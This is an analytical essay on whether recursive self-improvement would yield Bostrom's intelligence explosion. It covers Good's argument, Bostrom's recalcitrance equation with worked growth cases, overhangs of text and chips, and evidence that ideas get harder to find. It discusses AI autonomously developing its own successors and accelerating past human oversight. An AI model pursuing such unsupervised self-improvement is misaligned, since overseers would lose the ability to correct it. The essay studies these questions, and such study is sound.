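# Would recursive self-improvement produce the intelligence explosion Nick Bostrom described, and what could obstruct it?

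## What do "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level. The usual explanation of how it could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes AI more capable, so each gain helps produce the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days, months or a few years. Nobody had built such machines at the time. AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building new ones, and both phrases appear in company reports and newspapers with several different meanings.

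### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's phrase

The argument is half a century older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) said that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

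The philosopher David Chalmers later set the reasoning out as premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The premises are that human-level AI will come first, then AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step. If humans design a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design something better than anything humans can design, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

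Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. J. S. Hall pointed out that if humans can eventually build an AI that is their equal, the AI can presumably build its equal too, but this doesn't imply that either can keep improving itself without limit. Even if a machine is slightly better than its designers, the next improvement might be more than slightly harder to make.

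The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, with popularising it from 2001 and plausibly with coining it. Yudkowsky focused on improvements to whatever makes the discoveries. Humans have always made discoveries that help them make more, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI might rewrite its equivalent of the brain as well. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky expected the really fast phase to begin once an AI was "smart enough to do AI theory".

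That picture is of one program editing itself, which computer scientists still study. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) grades such programs using a scale in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Programs at the lowest level only alter their own code. Those at the middle level get better at their task within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Those at the top level get better at improving. Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the top level, and most of the self-improvement loops they review level off quickly, some after a few rounds. AI companies use a different process, in which many copies of a model help staff build a separate, newer model. Most of the recent debate is about this process, and levelling off in a single program's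 loop is only weak evidence about it.

### Helping, replacing, accelerating

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three things.

The loosest use of "recursive self-improvement" covers any AI that helps to build AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors". In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to early signs, reported by the AI company Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) deliberately includes cases where humans still do almost all the work.

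A much narrower definition of recursive self-improvement requires that no human take part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". The term spread across social media after that report, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Journalists have since begun to write "full" recursive self-improvement when they mean this narrower sense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

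Other writers focus mainly on whether progress speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed phrase and study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep progress accelerating even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs don't grow.

These are easy to confuse. Suppose a company's hundred researchers produce one new generation of AI model a year. The company gives them AI assistants that write code and run tests, and the next generation takes eight months. AI is helping to build AI, but the company still couldn't produce the next generation without the researchers.

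Suppose instead that the company replaces all hundred with AI systems that are equally able, fast and expensive, so that no human does any research. New generations still arrive once a year, because the same amount of work gets done.

Progress speeds itself up only if each generation improves the AI workforce by more than the research gets harder. If each generation doubles the amount of research the AI workforce completes in a month but needs three times as much research as the one before, a 12-month gap between generations grows to 18 months, then 27. Progress slows even though AI is building AI with no human involved. With the same doubling, but only one and a half times as much research needed for each generation, the gap shrinks from 12 months to 9, then to a little under 7. Full automation does not settle which case is closer to the truth, which is an empirical question.

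Yudkowsky also recognized this. In a comment on the 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart's tools made engineers more productive, but they did not speed up engineering enough to produce the next round of tools and keep the cycle going. Yudkowsky wrote that with weak enough returns, the recursive version of a process is slower than the original.

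Progress could speed itself up even while humans still do part of the work, as long as the part AI does matters enough. AI that could do all the research also might not be used to do it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability", where AI can match human researchers at equal cost, from automation, which regulation or slow adoption could hold back.

### What would count as an explosion?

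Bostrom focuses on superintelligence and how long it takes to reach. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, describes superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

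Other people mean years of progress compressed into months. Ord's example is a constant tenfold speed-up, in which each year brings the progress that human researchers alone would have made in a decade. The speed-up stays at tenfold, so faster progress does not lead to still faster progress. Ord thinks even this could be dangerous.

Economists and mathematicians often use a stricter definition. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The standard illustration goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and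 so on. These intervals add up to four years, so in this model computer speed goes to infinity by the end of the fourth year.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite growth, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier date. Growth can also keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. A quantity that grows 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, is still finite at every future time.

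A process can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. If unaided humans would need thirty years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a constant tenfold speed-up would cut that to three. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, even though progress doesn't accelerate after the initial jump. A measure of performance can also become infinite without any system being superintelligent. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes at a fixed set of tasks, that average becomes infinite, but only because its reliability on those tasks has reached 100 per cent. So evidence against infinite growth is not evidence against Bostrom's claim, and a steeply rising curve is not enough to establish it.

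The word "singularity" is also ambiguous. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (rapid technological change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines). OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman cannot have meant the strict sense when he said in the summer of 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

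### How a model gets better

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To improve one, researchers propose changes to the network's design, the training procedure, or the mix of data. They test these changes, usually by training smaller models with and without them, and discard most of them. The rest go into a large training run, called pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights to predict enormous quantities of text. In post-training, the model then learns from examples of good answers, from ratings, and from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code that must pass its tests. Engineers also improve the software that gives the finished model tools and lets it work through long tasks.

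Anthropic divides the work of AI development into engineering (writing the code, building the infrastructure, overseeing the runs) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). AI could improve any stage of the process, but the improvements would take very different amounts of time. Ord estimates that redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique takes decades.

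AI development uses three kinds of computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to train the final model, experimental compute to test ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that are working as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and about 90 per cent into experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product. They found no public data on how much inference compute companies spend on research. That gap matters because a company that automates its laboratory has to divide its chips between the AI researchers and their experiments.

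A model's capability depends on both compute and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and the developer can either use less compute or train a better model with the same amount. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year.

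The estimates they collect for recent models vary widely. One is that the efficiency of pretraining alone improves threefold a year. Two others, covering the whole process including post-training, are 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Over three years, those two rates would compound to gains of about 43-fold and 1,000-fold. There is also evidence that efficiency has grown faster for large models than for small ones, in which case no single figure describes its growth.

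Many mathematical models of self-improvement track efficiency because it is easier to define than intelligence. Ord notes that an explosion in such a model is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, in which the number of AIs grows but their quality stays the same. Ord treats this result as a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving that quality.

### Measuring capability

Researchers mostly measure models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell a good model from a better one. According to Anthropic, models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

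The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining results on many benchmarks into one score, so that harder tests still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that the time horizons of its own models were about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Across the industry, the time it took for time horizons to double had shortened from about seven months to about four.

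Both measures have weaknesses that matter for claims about an explosion. METR had too few long tasks, so it could report only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The time horizon also resembles the average time between mistakes, and Ord argues that it could become infinite while the model still lacked abilities such as creativity or continued learning on the job.

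A one-point gain on the ECI has no natural size, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on how the scale spaces its points. Chess programs, for example, have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A graph that bends upwards is therefore weak evidence of acceleration without a reason to prefer its scale.

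Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Speeding up code is easy to score, so AI may improve at it much faster than at work where nobody can quickly check the answer. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires nearly all skills of both kinds.

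## How did Bostrom argue for a rapid explosion?

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers how long a takeoff would last, which is a separate question from when it would begin. A person could think that human-level AI is a century away and still expect the transition from there to superintelligence to take a week.

Bostrom measures the takeoff against fixed levels of ability. It starts at the "human baseline", the abilities of a representative adult in a developed country in 2014, with that year's information sources and technological aids. The "civilization baseline" is higher, at the combined intellectual ability of all humanity in 2014. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond the civilization baseline. A machine slightly more intelligent than the best human scientist would still have most of the takeoff ahead of it.

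The three speeds of takeoff would leave people different amounts of time to respond. A takeoff lasting decades would give them time to train experts, test policies and negotiate treaties. In one lasting months or years, governments could use the systems they already had but would struggle to build new ones. A takeoff lasting minutes or days might be over before anyone noticed it, so the outcome would depend on preparations made before it began.

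Bostrom concedes that nothing this large has ever happened this fast. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took between decades and millennia. He nevertheless considers a slow takeoff improbable, and writes that if a takeoff occurs, "it will likely be explosive". He is more cautious at the end of the chapter, where a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" but he can't rule out a slow one. This conclusion covers takeoffs lasting from minutes to several years, and Bostrom puts no probabilities on it in the chapter.

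### Effort divided by resistance

The argument starts from an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a team doubles its effort and progress doesn't speed up, recalcitrance has doubled.

This equation defines recalcitrance, so no experiment could refute it. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, marks it "true by definition" in her discussion notes, which also reconstruct the whole argument in ten steps (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 6*). The argument therefore depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance behave around and above human level.

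Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be high for most routes to greater intelligence. Better diets have already brought most of their benefits in all but the poorest countries. Genetic selection is slow because the children have to grow up first. People put vast effort into improving organisations and networks, yet humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Bostrom thinks AI could be different because of its algorithms, the knowledge it can absorb and the computers it runs on.

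### Why an AI's algorithms might be easy to improve

Suppose programmers lack only one idea needed for human-level AI. Their systems will remain below human level until somebody has that idea. Bostrom suggests that the AI might then leap from below human level to radically above it without stopping in between.

A participant in Grace's reading group replied that single insights rarely have such large effects, and that this argument has no particular connection with intelligence. One could make the same argument about any unfinished project. The idea still has defenders. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, and that the world will be unprepared for it.

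Bostrom also imagines an AI with two parts, one using specialised techniques and the other reasoning generally. The AI always gives the better of their two answers. Suppose the specialised part scores 50 on some test and stays there, while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. For four months the AI's score doesn't move, and its makers may conclude that the AI has become very hard to improve. Then the general part overtakes the specialised one and the AI's score starts to rise by 10 points a month, which in Bostrom's terms means the recalcitrance of the whole system has plummeted.

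A third possibility, which Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, is that people judge intelligence on too narrow a scale, running from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, those two are almost in the same place. An AI climbing steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee would still seem stupid because it couldn't write a science paper. Then it would cross the whole human range in perhaps a month.

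The same participant pointed out that the two-part AI and the human-centred scale show how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but don't explain why recalcitrance would be low. This seems right. The general part of the two-part AI improves no faster after it overtakes the other part than before, and steady progress doesn't speed up because people notice it late. Both examples are good reasons to expect a surprise, but neither makes an accelerating rise to strong superintelligence more likely.

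Bostrom claims only that algorithms might be easy to improve in some circumstances, and says this is difficult to predict. His stronger argument is that an AI could become much more capable with the same algorithms.

### Unused text and unused chips

Bostrom uses "overhang" to mean a useful resource that already exists when AI reaches human level and that the AI can quickly exploit.

Bostrom's example for text is a machine that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old does, but reads at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that worked with 500 million web pages. This machine knows much less than an adult but thinks faster and remembers better, so overall it is about as capable as a human. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress, which makes it at least weakly superintelligent without any change to its algorithms.

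The AI's owners can add hardware by buying or renting more computers, then run more copies or faster ones. Bostrom estimates that if the first human-level system ran on a PC, a million dollars would be enough to scale it up by a factor of thousands. Customised chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. A system that already needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

Bostrom thought it less likely that useful algorithms would go unused, although an endnote suggests one case. When neural networks were first invented, they needed too much computation to work well, so researchers shelved them until fast graphics processors made them practical to run.

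The reading group's main objection was that developers would already have used up these stocks, since neither takes human-level intelligence to exploit. A machine that reads so fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was learning to read, and if extra computers are cheap and useful, its makers would probably have bought them already. One commenter also noted that overhangs are one-off gains in any case.

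One person in the discussion replied that the ability to use a resource might arrive suddenly, for example if weaker systems can't read at all. But they acknowledged that the sudden arrival would then need explaining.

A better reply is that the stocks don't have to be unused. An AI might already read far faster than people, remember far more and run as many copies at once, but reason less well than a human. When its reasoning catches up, the system as a whole will be well past human level. This is a good reason to expect the first AI with human-quality reasoning to be superhuman in other ways, but a weaker reason to expect rapid improvement afterwards, because the AI was already benefiting from its speed and its reading. If its reasoning improves gradually, its overall ability might too.

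Language models have since confirmed the objection about text. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the best models of 2019 as barely coherent, and those of early 2023 as fluent and widely knowledgeable. Developers trained these models on enormous quantities of text long before the models could do a researcher's job, whereas Bostrom's machine reads the library after it has learned to understand.

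Little of the overhang in its original form is left for a model that has already trained on most public text. Such a model could still learn from private sources, such as companies' internal code and laboratories' unpublished results, and a better learner might get more out of the same public text than earlier models did. But neither gain is comparable to what a system would get from reading the Library of Congress for the first time.

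Chips are a more plausible overhang today. Training a large model takes far more chips than running one copy, so when training ends the company already has the hardware to run a very large number of copies. This was also true of weak models, but thousands of copies are not much use to a laboratory until the model can do research, when they amount to a new research staff. The value of the chips could therefore jump near human level, which explains why nobody would have benefited earlier. However, the company also needs the chips to serve customers and run experiments, so it could not give all of them to the new staff.

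Buying many more chips is harder than it looked in the PC example. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, partly because the first human-level machine might come from a large project using costly supercomputers that nobody could cheaply scale up. The leading AI companies now work in much this way.

Both overhangs would return if *Foom & Doom 1* is right about a new and far more efficient kind of AI. The data centres that companies built for today's methods would then provide a huge surplus of computing power, and the new system would still have the public text to learn from. This requires that such a method exists and that researchers find it more or less in one step. If they find it through a series of partial improvements, each one will use up some of the surplus.

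### Who does the improving?

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance could be low, but also that takeoff could be fast or moderate even if recalcitrance stays constant or rises slightly, because the effort going into improving the AI will grow.

At first the extra effort comes from people. As an approach starts to look promising, researchers work harder on it, others join them, and investors pay for more computing power. Grace used renewable energy to test whether such a surge speeds up progress. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but Grace saw "surprisingly little relationship" between funding and the measures of technical progress, some of which had risen or fallen in almost a straight line. Another participant responded with the example of genome sequencing, where costs fell quickly after the human genome project boosted funding. Brundage cites Grace's result as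 a reason to doubt Bostrom, but one technology on each side is very little evidence.

Later the effort comes from the AI. Bostrom divides the optimization power acting on a system into three parts: its own, that of the project building it, and that of the rest of the world. The crossover is the point where

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

Improving the AI hardly changes the total effort well before this point, but well after it, a 10 per cent gain in the AI's ability raises the total by nearly 10 per cent, and this extra effort goes into the next gain.

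Grace illustrates the difference with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback would take a very long time to have a noticeable effect. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, improving all of them by 10 per cent might make the employees nearly 10 per cent more productive, and Google would then have reached the crossover.

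One participant accepted that a promising AI project would attract more effort, but thought this "very far from" showing that the project would come to rival the whole world in producing what it needs. Effort on particular projects increases all the time, and they don't end up rivalling the world. The participant also objected that Bostrom doesn't say how much effort would grow or where the crossover is. Grace made a similar criticism of the reconstructed argument. To get from human level to the crossover within years, Bostrom has to assume either that the crossover is close or that growth would be explosive even before it, and Grace considered this the most controversial step.

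The best answer is in an endnote in the book, where Bostrom limits the world's share of the effort to work that goes into improving the system in question. For a completely isolated project this share is close to zero, even though the project began with centuries of other people's science. So the AI only has to contribute more than its own developers and whatever outside help still reaches them.

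This lowers the bar a great deal, but today's companies are not isolated. They depend on other firms' chips and on published research, and Bostrom counts advances in both as outside effort. An AI could do nearly all of a company's research and still be short of the crossover if better chips were bringing most of the gains. Nor would the outside world stand still, since rival projects would be using AI as well. (The economist Robin Hanson's doubt that one project could leave all the others behind is a related objection.)

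### What the equation gives after the crossover

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes as the AI becomes more intelligent, and a little algebra makes this precise.

Let I be the AI's intelligence. Suppose that all the effort now comes from the AI and is proportional to I, and that recalcitrance is kI^p. The constant k sets the pace at the start. The exponent p sets how recalcitrance responds to intelligence. When I doubles, recalcitrance halves if p = −1, stays the same if p = 0, and doubles if p = 1. In units where effort equals I, the equation becomes

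dI/dt = I / (kI^p) = I^(1−p) / k

where dI/dt is the rate at which I grows. Starting from I = 1, the solution for p = 0 is I = e^(t/k), which is exponential growth. For any other p it is

I^p = 1 + pt/k

With p = 1, I grows linearly. With p below 0, the right-hand side shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = k/|p|. A negative power of I can be zero only if I is infinite, so the AI's intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. For every value of p, each doubling takes 2^p times as long as the one before.

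If k is one year, the results are as follows.

| p | Growth | First doubling | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Infinite after 1 year | 6 months | Just under 1 year |
| 0 | Exponential | 8 months | 7 years |
| 0.5 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 10 months | 61 years |
| 1 | Linear | 12 months | 999 years |
| 2 | Slowing down | 18 months | About 500,000 years |

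The first doubling takes between 6 and 18 months in every row, so someone who observed it would learn little about which row applied. The time to reach a thousandfold increase, however, differs by a factor of about half a million between the fastest and slowest rows.

A takeoff can still be rapid when recalcitrance is rising if k is small enough. If k is a day, a thousandfold gain in intelligence takes two months with p = 0.5 and under three years with p = 1. But a k of one day means the AI doubles its intelligence in about a day at the start, which assumes much of what Bostrom set out to show. An overhang can make up for a high p only briefly, because it gives the AI one large gain and growth then depends on p again.

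Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is constant, which gives the exponential growth in the table. In the second, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence (p = −1), and constant outside effort doubles the AI's ability every 18 months until the AI can contribute much itself. The crossover comes when the AI contributes as much effort as the outsiders. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months. The AI has improved a thousandfold just before the 18-month mark after the crossover, when the formula reaches infinity. Bostrom notes that physical limits would intervene before then, if nothing else did.

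Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers a case where effort and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence. Growth then settles to a constant rate, as in the p = 1 row, and Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion. The algebra is correct, but recalcitrance can rise in other ways. When p is between 0 and 1, it rises and growth still accelerates.

Benthall also writes that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility" of recalcitrance increasing with intelligence, and this is wrong. Bostrom raises it just after introducing the equation, because people often make the easiest improvements first. It comes up again for diet, genetic selection and software copies of human brains, and Bostrom writes that a fast takeoff could happen even with "moderately increasing" recalcitrance. But Benthall has found a real gap. Bostrom never works out a case in which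 recalcitrance rises, so readers can't see how much slower the takeoff would be. (Benthall's other argument, that an AI can't get much better at prediction by modifying itself alone, doesn't depend on this one.)

### Is there really one quantity called intelligence?

The equation treats intelligence as a single number. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, this leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of many separate abilities, there is no single quantity to put into the equation. If it is a general measure like IQ, a machine could score very highly and still be useless at designing AI.

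The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, had addressed a similar complaint in a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* notes that Bostrom called the equations "intended for illustration only". MIRI prefers Chalmers' version of the argument, in which programming is the self-improving ability and other abilities improve along with it. This version avoids the dilemma, but it requires showing that programming ability would accelerate and that the other abilities would keep up.

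Even for a single ability, the size of p depends on the scale used to measure it. If researchers replaced I with its square, every p in the table would halve. Growth that was linear on the old scale would accelerate on the new one. But exponential growth would remain exponential, and infinite growth would remain infinite. So the sign of p matters more than its exact value, at least until someone settles on a scale.

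### Evidence for falling or rising recalcitrance

Bostrom took the 18-month doubling from the history of computing. It is roughly the pace of Moore's law, under which computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months, combined with advances in software. If constant effort produced those doublings, recalcitrance must have fallen as computers improved, which is the p = −1 case.

But the effort was not constant. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that the chip industry employed more and more people and spent more on new factories, so chips alone did not improve this quickly for a given effort. He thinks the figure is more plausible once software is included. The result depends heavily on how much effort grew. If effort doubled whenever performance doubled, the same record implies p = 0. If effort grew faster than performance, p was above zero and recalcitrance was rising.

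The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in remarks that Brundage quotes, gave a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise steeply. He suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of "exponentially growing complexities", and that human intelligence may face the same wall. This could be why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, aren't superintelligent. If recalcitrance grew exponentially with intelligence, growth would eventually be slower than in any row of the table. A participant in Grace's group made a related point: the time needed to find the best schedule for a large number of tasks is thought to grow exponentially with the number of tasks, so even enormous gains in computing power would allow only slightly larger problems to be solved. The participant added that programs for hard problems of this kind had improved a great deal in practice, and wasn't sure how much that weakened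 the argument.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that Bostrom's assumptions about growth lack support. This is a fair criticism of the case for p at or below zero. Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might drop near human level, but the only historical evidence that it would keep falling is the record of computing, which is equally consistent with rising recalcitrance if effort grew fast enough. Bostrom acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was "not yet well characterized".

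## Does self-improvement by itself lead to an explosion?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats an intelligence explosion as a question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which increases the thinking it can do. For an explosion to happen, each improvement must increase it enough for the AI to make the next, harder improvement.

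Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, as an illustration. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depended on the length of each cycle as well as on k, and the same is true of AI.

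Yudkowsky describes what could happen to AI at low, middling and high returns on self-improvement. At low returns, in the "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). If w is a million, the first return is about 14, and reinvesting those 14 units raises the return by roughly 0.00001. At middling returns, in the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that was already growing exponentially because intelligent people were reinvesting their discoveries.

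Yudkowsky argues for the explosion partly from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains were not becoming exponentially harder to improve. Human history may also understate what an AI could do, since people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

Yudkowsky calls this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument is some evidence against progress fizzling out between ape and human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about the range above human level. Natural selection also didn't become better at designing brains as brains improved, so the fossil record can't show how fast intelligence would grow when the designer improves along with the design.

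Chalmers made the required assumption explicit in a 2012 reply to critics, which Yudkowsky quotes. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose humans at level 100 build an AI at level 110. If that 10 per cent gain lets the AI design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the series goes 110, 121, 133 and so on without limit. If each gain yields only half as large a gain in the next generation, the series goes 110, 115.5, 118.4 and never gets past about 121. The second series does not produce an explosion, even though every machine in it designs a better one, as Good's argument requires.

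Even full proportionality doesn't determine how long each generation takes to design. If each took longer than the last, the unlimited series could climb more and more slowly.

### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's growth assumptions applies here too. He argues that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear growth in performance. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because whether growth appears linear depends on the scale used to measure performance, as with chess ratings. There is better evidence that easy improvements tend to come first.

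Much of this evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They found that steady progress required ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. In the American economy as a whole, productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by about 5.2 per cent a year.

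Economists describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort, and the left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of A. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles.

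The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. When A and I both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I, because the two terms on the right-hand side must then cancel to leave a constant. For the American economy, that ratio is 1.4/5.2, or about 0.27. Bloom and co-authors' own method gives about 0.32.

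In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-estimated r from the American data and got 0.25, but they doubt that the data can support any such figure. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three for telling λ and β apart. They could not rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number but a weaker reason to think that r is high, because anyone who accepts for other reasons that research drives productivity gets a low r from the same data.

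More importantly, rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but AI research would directly increase its own workforce, and might do so fast enough to compensate.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the supply of chips is fixed. If a new method halves the computing needed to run each AI researcher, the company can run twice as many. Research effort I then rises in proportion to A, and the Jones equation becomes

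dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is exponential if the exponent on A is exactly 1. It accelerates if the exponent is higher, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1.

A loop like this may have outrun diminishing returns before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew faster the larger it was. More people came up with more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. The pattern broke down in the twentieth century, when birth rates fell and better technology no longer made the population grow faster.

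Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Efficiency affects the pace of further improvement through two loops. One is direct: researchers have more to build on, but the easiest ideas have gone. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, runs from efficiency to capability and from capability to better or faster research. Acceleration sustains itself when

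(direct effect) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

For example, suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency directly raises the pace of improvement by 0.4 per cent. With no other feedback, efficiency grows by a smaller percentage each year. Now suppose that the same 1 per cent also makes the AI 1 per cent more capable, which raises the pace by a further 0.7 per cent. The total is 1.1 per cent, so the growth rate rises. If the second effect were 0.5 per cent, the total would be 0.9 per cent and the growth rate would fall.

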